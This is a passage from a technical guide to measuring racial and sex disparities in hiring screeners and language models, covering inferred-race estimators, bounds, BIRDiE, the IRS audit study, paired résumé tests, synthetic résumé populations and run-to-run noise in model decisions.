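Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race from census tract alone. The thresholded estimator exaggerated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, generally by more at higher cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. A low cut-off did better only because two opposing errors came closer to cancelling out, and an auditor could not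 count on that elsewhere.

The weighted estimator underestimated the gaps. To see why, return to the screener and suppose that the auditor gives 2,000 applicants a probability of 0.70 and the other 8,000 a probability of 0.075, instead of labelling them. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If the errors are unrelated to decisions, 432 of the 2,000 applicants advance and 2,328 of the 8,000. The weighted rate for B is

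(0.70 × 432 + 0.075 × 2,328) / 2,000 = 23.9%.

The rate for A is 28.5%, so the estimated gap is 4.7 points, further from 12 than the 7.5 points estimated from labels. Probabilities are better than labels for counting the members of B, but not necessarily for comparing the groups.

The weighted estimator divides each decision between the groups as if members of A and B with the same probability advanced at the same rate. Chen and colleagues show that its error for group B is

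−E[Cov(G, Y | Z)] / P(B),

where G is 1 for members of B and 0 for everybody else, Y is the decision, and Z is the information behind the inference, such as name and address. The covariance is negative if members of B do worse than members of A with the same Z. The estimated rate for B is then too high, and the gap too small. In the case with selective errors, members of A and B with the same probability advance at similar rates, and the weighted estimate is 11.0 points.

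The error disappears if Z includes every input the system uses. Applicants with identical inputs get identical decisions, so their race can make no further difference. The weighted estimator is therefore more promising for software than for human decisions, because the auditor rarely knows everything a human decision-maker considered.

The auditor would have to update each probability using the other inputs. Suppose an applicant's name and address give even odds of belonging to B. Half of A and three quarters of B are in the low qualification tier, so the odds rise to 1.5 (a probability of 0.60) for a low-tier applicant and fall to 0.5 (0.33) for a high-tier applicant. This assumes that tier is unrelated to name and address within each group. Census tables do not contain these tier shares, so the auditor needs another source for them and for the distribution of every other input within each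 group, including the wording of the résumé.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the errors

An auditor who does not want to make such assumptions can calculate every disparity consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) treats this as a problem of combining two datasets, one with names, addresses and decisions, and the other with names, addresses and race. Neither dataset shows how race and decisions are related.

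Among the 2,000 applicants with a probability of 0.70, the auditor knows that 1,400 belong to B and that 432 advanced. The number of B members who advanced could be from 0 to 432. Among the other 8,000 applicants, it could be from 0 to 600. In general, if a set of n people includes b members of B and y people who advanced, the overlap is at least b + y − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of b and y.

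Between 0 and 1,032 members of B therefore advanced. A's rate could be anywhere from 34.5 percentage points higher than B's, if none did, to 30 points lower, if 1,032 did, so the data do not establish which group the screener favours.

Kallus and colleagues prove that no method can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or data. Without them, the disparity can be determined exactly only if, for every combination of proxy values, the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision. More accurate inference does narrow the bounds. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.005, labels based on them would be 99.2% correct, and with errors unrelated to decisions, the bounds would run from 9.2 to 14.2 points.

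Ordinary data are rarely that good. Kallus and colleagues inferred race from county, income or both in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications. The resulting bounds all contained the true disparity, but none ruled out zero. The income-based bounds narrowed when the researchers assumed that the relationships in the data change smoothly with income. The narrower bounds showed that White applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but the size of the gap was still unclear.

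Bounds were more useful in their study of an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Certain genetic variants are closely related to both race and the right dose. They used these variants to infer race and could show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

### Using surnames to recover the gap

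McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, get a single estimate by assuming instead that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people who share a race, a place of residence and any other recorded characteristics. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), allows race itself to affect the outcome in any way.

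Suppose that two surnames are equally common among applicants from one neighbourhood. Bearers of the first have a 0.8 probability of belonging to B, and 20.4% of them advance. For the second, the figures are 0.3 and 26.4%. If a and b are the rates for A and B in that neighbourhood, then

0.2a + 0.8b = 20.4%
0.7a + 0.3b = 26.4%.

The solution is a = 30% and b = 18%, a gap of 12 points. The weighted estimator would give 3.0 points for the same applicants. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits all the equations together with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%.

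McCartan and colleagues tested the method on a million North Carolina voters, using party registration as the outcome. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of White voters. The weighted estimate of this gap was 24.1 points, the thresholded estimate was 32.5, and the estimate from the better of two BIRDiE models was 48.5. Using more precise addresses to infer race made little difference to any of the methods.

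The surname assumption is plausible for party registration but doubtful for a screener that reads names. Suppose the screener takes 5 points off everybody with the first surname, whatever their group. Their rate falls to 15.4%, and the equations give a gap of 22 points, although the true gap is 14.5. The assumption is more believable if the employer removes names before the screener sees the applications.

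The assumption can also fail when a racial category is too broad. The US census counts people of Indian and Vietnamese origin as Asian, but their surnames differ, and their incomes may too. McCartan and colleagues suggest estimating national origin from surnames and adding it to the model. If the estimated disparity hardly changes, the assumption is more credible.

An auditor can also use BIRDiE to compare equally qualified applicants by treating each combination of tier and decision as a separate outcome. This requires surnames to be unrelated to tier as well as to the decision, again among people of the same race and location.

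The method also works outside the United States if suitable name data exist. *ℓBISG* (2026) infers group membership from lists of names typical of each group, instead of tables of how common each name is in each group. It performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina. It was also tested with BIRDiE, including on predicting religious sect in Lebanon.

When an audit covers several groups, the data may measure some comparisons much better than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) examines income disparities among four racial groups in the Adult census data, treating race as unobserved. After adjustment for age, education and sex, the best-measured comparison had about 31 times as much usable variation in the inferred probabilities as the worst. An auditor should therefore report a separate margin of error for each comparison.

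### Adding a small labelled sample

An auditor who knows the group of even a modest number of applicants can drop many of these assumptions. If the auditor learns the group of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, about 200 of them will be in B. The auditor can then get an unbiased estimate of the 12-point gap without inferring anything from names, but its margin of error will be about 6 points.

The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same 1,000 answers by using the inferred labels to choose the sample. They know everyone's label and decision, so they can sample 250 people from each of the four combinations. They then multiply the share of B in each sample by the number of applicants in that combination to estimate how many belong to B. In the case with selective errors, about two thirds of the 270 applicants who were labelled B and advanced belong to B, as do about 7% of the 2,490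 who were labelled A and advanced. This gives 180 + 180 = 360 members of B who advanced, which is correct. The margin of error falls to about 4.5 points.

An auditor needs to sample people from both labels and look at the decisions made about them. Checking only the people labelled B will miss the 600 members of B labelled A. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes this point about labels that AI assigns to data, such as whether a LinkedIn job posting offers remote work. It proposes reading records labelled "yes" and records labelled "no", together with their outcomes, to measure whether the errors are selective instead of assuming that they are not.

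The remaining assumption is that the people who answer are representative of everyone with the same label and decision. That assumption would fail in the earlier survey example, where rejected members of B were less likely to reply than rejected members of A. Asking people their group on the application form would again avoid much of the problem.

Sometimes the labelled sample is too small for a useful estimate, or it comes from matched records that do not represent everybody. It can still help the auditor to narrow the range of possible disparities. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine the weighted estimator with a linear estimator, which is the slope from a regression of decisions on the inferred probabilities. They show that

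weighted = true gap − E[Cov(Y, G | p)] / Var(G)
linear = true gap + E[Cov(Y, p | G)] / Var(p),

where p is the inferred probability of belonging to B and the gaps are B's rate minus A's. The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances have the same sign.

To check this, the auditor uses the labelled sample to answer two questions. Among people with the same inferred probability of belonging to B, do members of B do worse than members of A? Within each true group, do people with a higher inferred probability do worse? If the answers are both yes or both no, the estimates are valid bounds. The sample only has to show the direction of each difference, which can take fewer people than estimating the gap itself.

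The examples above show the bounds working and failing (all figures are in points, with gaps against B or the disadvantaged group counted as positive):

| Case | Weighted | True gap | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener, errors unrelated to decisions | 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Screener, selective errors | 11.0 | 12 | 28.2 |
| Lender that favours the disadvantaged group within neighbourhoods | 18.4 | 10 | 115 |

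The bounds fail for the lender because members of the disadvantaged group do better than their neighbours, while people in mostly disadvantaged areas do worse than people elsewhere. A labelled sample would show that these two differences have opposite signs. The impossible gap of 115 points is also a warning, but an auditor cannot expect every failure to be this obvious.

### The US tax-audit study

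The best-known use of this approach is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a study of which taxpayers the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) inferred it from names and addresses for about 148 million tax returns, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They also matched some of the taxpayers to records of self-reported race and found evidence that the sign condition held.

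They estimated that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, when the overall rate was only 0.54%. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The labelled records provided clear evidence of a disparity in this case, whereas the assumption-free bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not determine which group had the higher rate.

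The estimate alone does not explain the disparity, so the study also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate different rules for choosing whom to audit. The simulations covered people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Rules that targeted overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while rules that targeted the most unpaid tax selected them less often. An IRS policy of prioritising overclaimed credits could therefore produce much of the disparity among these claimants, even if nobody used race.

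### Inference built for one audit

An auditor with labelled data can also train the inference method specifically for the audit. Xin and colleagues cite Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2024), whose models use labelled examples and information about the outcome's context to produce calibrated estimates of disparities. General-purpose BISG, by contrast, assigns a person the same race probabilities whether the audit concerns car insurance, mortgages or jobs.

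The most useful extra information is the decision. McCartan and colleagues show that the weighted estimator is unbiased if the probabilities correctly account for the decision. The four-way sample does this simply, by estimating a separate probability of belonging to B for each combination of label and decision. A trained model can do the same for many more kinds of applicant.

However, the probabilities are valid only for the decisions and applicants they were built from. If the employer updates the screener and it starts to advance different people, last year's probabilities for advanced applicants may no longer be accurate. The auditor then needs new labelled data.

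### Choosing a method

An auditor can choose among these methods by working down the following list and stopping at the first that fits:

1. **A representative labelled sample is available.** Combine it with the inferred labels, sampling from every combination of label and decision. Check whether the margin of error is small enough for the question. A margin of 4.5 points is enough to show that a 12-point gap exists, but not to tell 12 points from 9.
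2. **The labelled sample is small or unrepresentative.** Use it to check the two signs. If they match, report the range between the weighted and linear estimates. The auditor still has to argue that the signs would be the same for people outside the sample.
3. **There is no labelled sample, but the auditor knows every input to the system and how each varies by group.** Include all the inputs in the inferred probabilities and use the weighted estimator.
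4. **The system does not use names, directly or indirectly.** Use BIRDiE, and repeat the analysis with estimated national origin to see whether the result changes.
5. **None of these applies.** Report the assumption-free bounds. If they include zero, the auditor cannot say which group the system favours.

The screener in the running example reads résumés with names on them, so BIRDiE is a poor choice. Including every input would mean modelling how the wording of résumés differs between the groups, which requires résumés labelled by group. The employer would do better to ask a random sample of applicants to state their group when they apply.

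If a regulator requires a thresholded estimate, as Colorado's draft rules in effect would, the auditor should repeat it with several cut-offs and publish all the results. Stable results do not prove that the estimate is right, because every cut-off can share the same bias. But if the gap grows from 8 points to 15 as the cut-off rises, readers will know that its size depends heavily on the choice of cut-off.

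## Building matched and synthetic test inputs

An auditor who can submit inputs to the system can skip the inference and run a paired test, varying only a cue such as a name. Social scientists developed this design to study human employers, and testing software requires most of the same decisions.

### From job adverts to software

Early hiring audits sent pairs of trained actors, one from each group, to real job interviews. Researchers matched the actors on height, dress and manner, but could not match them on everything, and the actors knew what the study was about. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending fictitious résumés instead of actors. They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago, and assigned each a name at random. Employers called back 9.65%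 of applicants with names such as Emily Walsh and 6.45% of those with names such as Lakisha Washington. The 3.2-point gap was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but these differences cancelled out on average, so an audit that pooled all the companies would have found no sex discrimination.

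Random assignment allows a causal conclusion. When a coin toss decides whether a résumé gets a name from list a or list b, the two sets of résumés are alike on average in everything else, so the gap in callbacks estimates the average effect of the names. Small imbalances can still arise by chance. In the larger experiment, 48.5% of the applicants with Black names had an associate degree, compared with 47.6% of those with white names. Kline and colleagues adjusted for this and found a gap of 2.1 points.

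Software allows a stronger design because an auditor can submit the same résumé to a screener under two names and see both potential outcomes, whereas an employer would notice the duplicate. This works if the screener keeps no memory of the first version and always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés twice, and 250 advance with either name, 50 only with the name from list a, and 20 only with the name from list b. The rates are 30% and 27%, so the average effect is 3 points, but the name changed the outcome for 70 résumés. Submitting each résumé once, with a random name, would show only the average effect.

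If the screener ranks applicants against one another, the auditor should run each version separately against the same pool of other applicants, because versions entered in the same round would compete for the same places.

### How many names, and which

A test with one name per group cannot separate the effect of race from other effects of the two names chosen. Bertrand and Mullainathan used nine first names for each combination of race and sex. Among the Black women's names, callback rates ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, though each name appeared on only about 200 résumés, so chance could explain much of the spread.

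The risk is easy to quantify. If names within a group truly differ in their effects with a standard deviation of τ, and the auditor draws n names at random for each group, the choice of names adds an error to the measured gap with a standard deviation of

τ√(2/n).

With τ = 2 points, this error is 2.8 points for one name per group, 0.9 for nine, 0.6 for nineteen and 0.4 for fifty. Submitting more résumés with the same names does not reduce it. Kline and colleagues used nineteen first names per group and combined them with surnames to make about 500 full names. They detected no differences between the first names within a group, which suggests that τ was small for those employers, but an auditor of a new system does not know in advance whether τ will be small.

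The names also have to convey the group to readers. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common among one race in Massachusetts birth records, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not perceive that way. When readers miss the cue, the measured effect shrinks. If perceiving an applicant as Black lowers the chance of a callback by 4 points, and readers perceive 70% of the names on one list as Black and 5% of those on the other, the measured gap will be only 4 × (0.70 − 0.05) = 2.6 points.

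For a language model, the equivalent is to ask it which group the applicant belongs to. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) did this with résumés that carried several cues at once, including names and memberships. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The study's comparisons with "white" résumés may therefore be comparisons with résumés that don't signal any group.

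But a cue that fails this check can still affect a model's answers. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo2 never identified users who wrote in African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the two other models they tested. A system can respond to the words in a cue without classifying the person who wrote them, so an auditor should not discard a cue just because the model fails to name the group.

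### What else a name signals

A name can suggest social class, age and nationality as well as race. The problem is worse for names chosen to be distinctive. Among all white girls in the Massachusetts records, 83.9% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70.2% of Black girls. For the girls' names in the experiment, the figures were 91.7% and 61.0%. By this measure of class, the gap between the names was more than twice the gap between the two populations.

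To test whether class explained their result, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names within each combination of race and sex. If employers were reacting to class, names typical of better-educated families should have received more callbacks, but they received slightly fewer in all four groups. This is weak evidence against the class explanation, because each group had only eight or nine names and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

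An auditor can reduce class differences between name lists by choosing Black names that are common in well-educated families, but these names signal race less clearly. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Because highly recognisable names mix race with class, using both kinds and reporting the results separately shows how much the choice matters.

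Age is easier to handle. First names go in and out of fashion, so the auditor should draw names from those given in the applicants' birth years. Small additions can also carry unintended meaning. Keita and colleagues put "Mrs." on some women's résumés and "Ms." on others, and the choice of title changed the salary gap between men and women by about $500 in one of the five models they tested, GPT-3.5.

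### What to hold fixed

The two versions in a pair should be identical apart from the cue, and a program can check this. Keita and colleagues rejected any set of résumés that differed outside the inserted cues. The rest of the résumé is harder to choose, because the effect of a name can depend on it. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the racial gap was 2.3 points for weaker résumés and 4.1 points for stronger ones. In the running example, members of B likewise lose 4 points because of résumé wording in the high qualification tier and none in the low tier, so a test that used only low-tier résumés would not detect the screener's bias.

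The base résumés should resemble those the system receives and include enough borderline cases, because a résumé that would be rejected under any name can't show whether the screener treats names differently. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 83% of the job adverts produced no callback for any of the résumés sent.

Some features are better varied than held fixed. Kline and colleagues randomised age, schools, work history and club memberships independently of the name, so their result does not depend on one applicant's details. Holding a feature fixed can also weaken the cue, as in the earlier example of the historically Black college.

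The job advert also affects the results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the ratings of women, and adverts with words such as "supportive" partly reversed this. In the main experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording (from Regional Director to Patient Care Coordinator, for instance), which is realistic but makes it harder to tell which change affected the ratings. The candidates' sex and race were also stated outright, and these labels were the main cause of the differences. Even so, the results of testing a screener with one advert may not hold for others.

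### Dialect and faces

Systems that read free text or images can pick up group membership without a name. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who used African American English. Dialect is a realistic cue in chatbot conversations and video interview transcripts, where people use their own words.

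Dialect is also the hardest cue to isolate, because changing it means rewriting the message. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate requests from standard American English and had a native speaker of African American English review the results. "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The rewriting also lowered the text's reading level. Because there is no neutral white dialect to use as a comparison, they compared the rewritten requests with the originals, so some of the difference may reflect grammar or informality. A third version in informal standard English would help an auditor find out how much.

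For systems that process photographs, Yu and colleagues generated headshots from prompts that specified age, race and sex. They generated a new face for each applicant because any single face, like any single name, has its own peculiarities. An image classifier's labels matched the intended race and sex in every case, while another program's age estimates were off by an average of 6.6 years. These checks do not cover hairstyle, glasses or attractiveness, which the image generator may vary by race or sex. An auditor would need people to rate the photographs on such features before attributing a difference in scores to race.

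### When cues disagree

Researchers usually choose one cue and treat the result as the effect of race or sex. Tonneau and colleagues tested this practice with 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

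For every prompt, they measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. They then calculated the correlation between two cues' shifts across prompts. A correlation of 1 means that both cues move the answers up and down in the same pattern.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, two different lists of names | 0.99 |
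| Same group, name and plain statement | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversation and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |

The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it signalled. This is partly because both versions of a cue add the same material to the prompt, and a line that gives the user's name can change an answer whatever the name is.

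The models could have treated Black and white users differently despite the 0.98 correlation, because a correlation ignores constant differences. A model that recommended exactly $2,000 less to every Black user would still produce a correlation of 1. To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for the two groups in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least one cue suggested the model favoured Black users while another suggested it favoured white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The results for sex were similar.

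They also calculated how often an auditor using a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues about which group the model favoured. This happened in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex. Dialect and earlier conversations disagreed most often, and names rarely did. Names aren't necessarily the most accurate cue, though, because agreeing with the majority doesn't show that a cue is right. A name in a memory line may be too weak a signal to change the model's responses much. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a plain statement of their race, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names.

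Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would give, and reporting each cue's result and the range across cues instead of an average. For a résumé screener, the cues would be names, memberships and perhaps the style of the covering letter, but not a line stating the applicant's race, which few real résumés contain. If the cues give conflicting results, the auditor should say so. For example, "The model favours white users" would be the wrong summary of a system that penalises a dialect but slightly favours a list of names.

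### Separating a name from the words around it

Real résumés contain many cues at once, so some auditors change several together. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same, but changed the name and title, the pronouns, a sentence about memberships and languages, and some descriptive phrases. Following common stereotypes, they used phrases such as "people manager" in the women's versions and "technical lead" in the men's.

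Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% ($756 to $2,715 a year). The senior role did not consistently shrink the gap. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model. Each racial group also had its own sentence about memberships, so the study cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of that sentence's content.

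The same doubt applies to the salary gap. A model might pay more for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager" whoever the applicant is. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 of the résumés, in which they also made the two crossed versions: a man's name with the women's phrases, and a woman's name with the men's phrases. With all four versions, the total gap splits exactly into an effect of the name, title and pronouns and an effect of the phrases. For the ordinary recruiter, the results were as follows (as percentages of the average salary for the women's versions):

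| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Phrases | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

The phrases raised the salary in every model and both roles. The name, title and pronouns did so in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but only in Llama for the senior expert. GPT-4o-mini would have looked biased against women's names in the main study, when the evidence points to the phrases alone. (GPT-3.5 is missing because its developer had retired it by then.)

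Whether the effect of the phrases counts as bias depends on why they are there. If women and men with the same experience describe it differently, a screener that rewards the men's style will disadvantage women, and the employer should know. But the researchers wrote these phrases to fit the stereotypes, and did not measure how often real applicants use them. The experiment therefore shows that the models respond to such wording, but not how much this matters for a real pool of applicants.

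The inserted phrases also contaminated another result. The models' written recommendations described women with more words for warmth and men with more words for assertiveness, but much of this difference came from repeating the phrases. To correct for this, Keita and colleagues deleted the words inserted in either version from both recommendations. Deleting only each version's own words would have created a false gap. For example, "strong" appeared only in the men's phrases, so it would have disappeared only from the men's recommendations. After the correction, the difference in warmth vanished for two of the five models in the recruiter role, while 70% of it remained for DeepSeek.

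### Building a population instead of pairs

A paired test holds qualifications fixed, so it cannot detect a disparity that arises through them. In the running example, 8 points of the screener's 12-point disparity arise through the qualification tier. Another 2 points arise through résumé wording, and changing the names on résumés can detect only the part of those 2 points that is due to the name itself.

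Yu and colleagues built *PopResume* to capture the rest. Its 60,884 synthetic résumés cover five occupations, including nurses, software developers and construction labourers. Each one starts as a row of data:

1. The US census bureau's annual survey supplies real combinations of sex, race, age, state and education for people in the occupation.
2. A model fitted to a long-running household survey predicts years of experience.
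3. Social security records supply a first name typical of the person's sex and age, and census tables supply a surname typical of their race.
4. Fixed rules turn the row into a résumé, with fictional schools and employers.

Men and women in this population differ in education and experience roughly as they do in the workforce. When a model scores the résumés from 0 to 100, the auditor can estimate path-specific effects. Yu and colleagues separate the effect through qualifications (education and experience) from the effect through name and address, which they call redlining. The estimated size of each effect depends on which route is changed first, so they average the results from both orders. The same dependence on order appeared earlier, when splitting the screener's gap gave either 4 points or 3.

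The tests covered four models on each of 30 combinations of occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, 120 cases in all. Qualifications and the name and address both mattered in 53 cases. Only qualifications mattered in six, and only the name and address in another six. In six more, a direct effect and an indirect effect cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have shown no difference. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

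In 49 of the 80 cases without photographs, the models showed a direct effect, meaning one that runs through neither qualifications nor name and address. The résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred these from details such as names and used them directly. But an effect that passes through a name is, by definition, not direct. Once age, race, education, experience, name and state are fixed, nothing else in these résumés depends on sex, so the true direct effect of sex should be zero.

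Their estimates for accountants suggest what went wrong. Positive numbers favour men:

| Model | Total effect | Qualifications | Name and address | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.02 | −3.05 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 1.59 | −2.63 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 2.03 | −6.21 | 5.25 |

The effects in the last two columns are large and nearly cancel out. Separating them requires men with typically female names, and there are very few. Yu and colleagues also sorted first names into broad categories such as "male-typical" and "neutral" before the analysis, so any information lost in the sorting could reappear as a direct effect. If both columns reflect the name, its effect is closer to their sum, which ranges from 0.3 points in men's favour to 1.0 point against them. The same problem could affect some of the cases where effects seemed to cancel out.

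### What each design misses

Paired tests can produce profiles that rarely occur in reality. If an auditor changes Emily to Ryan on a résumé that mentions captaining a women's hockey team, the mismatch may cause a strange score. The crossed versions in Keita and colleagues' experiment have a milder form of this problem. An auditor can remove the conflicting details, but this makes the résumés blander than real ones. Pairs also give every combination equal weight, however rare it is among applicants. A 3-point penalty for a distinctive name contributes less to the overall disparity if only a tenth of the group has such a name.

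Synthetic populations avoid these problems but depend on assumptions about how real résumés come about. *PopResume* assumes that first names depend only on sex and age, but they also depend on race, which is why the Boston and Chicago experiment was possible. A Black applicant in this population is no more likely than a white one to be called Lakisha, and only the surname carries information about race. Addresses give the state but not the neighbourhood, so the "redlining" route omits most of the neighbourhood discrimination that the word originally described. Because the schools are fictional, an audit cannot measure any effect of attending a historically Black college. The people in the survey already have jobs in the occupation, while an employer's applicants include many who do not.

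The causal graph is also open to dispute. Yu and colleagues put education on the qualification route for every occupation, though they acknowledge that other classifications are possible. Their choice is reasonable for nurses, but a construction firm that preferred labourers with degrees might struggle to show a business necessity. Moving education off the qualification route would make an apparently defensible disparity indefensible, with no change in the model or the data.

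They also acknowledge that nobody has checked whether their method recovers the right answer, and suggest testing it on models with a known bias. In a simple version, which would take an afternoon, the auditor replaces the language model with a formula that scores only education and experience. If the analysis then shows an effect of names or a direct effect of sex, the analysis is wrong.

The two designs work best together. An auditor can start with a realistic population, estimate how much of the disparity arises through differences in qualifications, and then swap only the first names on the same résumés and rescore them. The swap needs no causal graph, and it creates résumés for men with women's names, which the population lacks. For the accountants' résumés, it would show directly whether Gemini's response to names is closer to 6 points or 1.

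## Running a paired test on a language model and reading the result

A language model can give two different answers to the same résumé, so an auditor who swaps the name and sees "advance" become "reject" cannot be sure that the name caused the change. Comparisons are also so easy to run that an auditor can run many, and some will look like bias by chance. Most of the procedure for a paired test deals with these two problems.

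### Before the first request

Before collecting data, the auditor should write down the main comparison's cue, outcome, prompt and settings, and how large a gap would matter. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons on an unbiased screener, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, but fixed one main test in advance. The main test was whether models that favour Black job applicants when rating applications one at a time would penalise them when ranking applications side by side.

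The number of résumés to test depends on how often the two versions of a résumé get different decisions. If this happens in a share d of n pairs, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). An auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. In the earlier example, 70 of 1,000 résumés got different decisions, so d is 7%, and detecting a 1-point gap would take about 5,500 résumés. If d were 20%, it would take about 15,700.

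Submitting the same few résumés many times does not make up for having too few distinct résumés. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) started with six medical cases. With six cases, the smallest p-value its case-level test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031, however often each model answered. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if identity had no effect, and 0.031 is too large to remain significant after a correction for several comparisons.

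Each résumé should also appear equally often with each group's names. Vohra and Ravikiran broke this rule by accident when they tested two rewordings of their instructions. Their schedule gave Black names to weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01 points.

The order of requests matters because providers can update their models without notice. If the auditor submits every résumé from list a on Monday and every résumé from list b on Tuesday, an overnight update will look like an effect of the names. Submitting résumés from both lists in random order prevents this. When a model ranks several applicants at once, each group should also appear equally often in each position in the prompt.

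### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often a system changes its answer when the input stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for language models that made a series of clinical decisions about sixteen invented patients. They ran each case ten times on their main model and compared every pair of runs. The decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons overall. The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care, at 2.2%, and highest for caution about controlled drugs, at 17.9%, where the researchers had supplied no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor developer predicted it. Auditors therefore have to measure the floor for each system and decision they audit.

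The floor also depends on "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer never changed an answer. A model on a provider's servers still changed its answer in 2.3% of comparisons, because the arithmetic on a shared server can vary slightly with the other requests the server is handling.

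An auditor should not test at temperature zero if the product runs at a higher setting. At zero, a name that lowers a candidate's chance of advancing from 51% to 49% flips the decision every time, even though it hardly changes how often the candidate advances at a normal setting.

The earlier example attributed all 70 changed outcomes to the name, which assumes a noise floor of zero. If the screener changes its answer for 5% of résumés submitted twice, the auditor should expect about 50 changes even if the names have no effect.

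It is tempting to compare the share of decisions that change with the noise floor and stop there, but this is a weak test. Let p be the chance that a résumé advances with a name from list a, and q its chance with a name from list b. The probability that the two versions get different decisions is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

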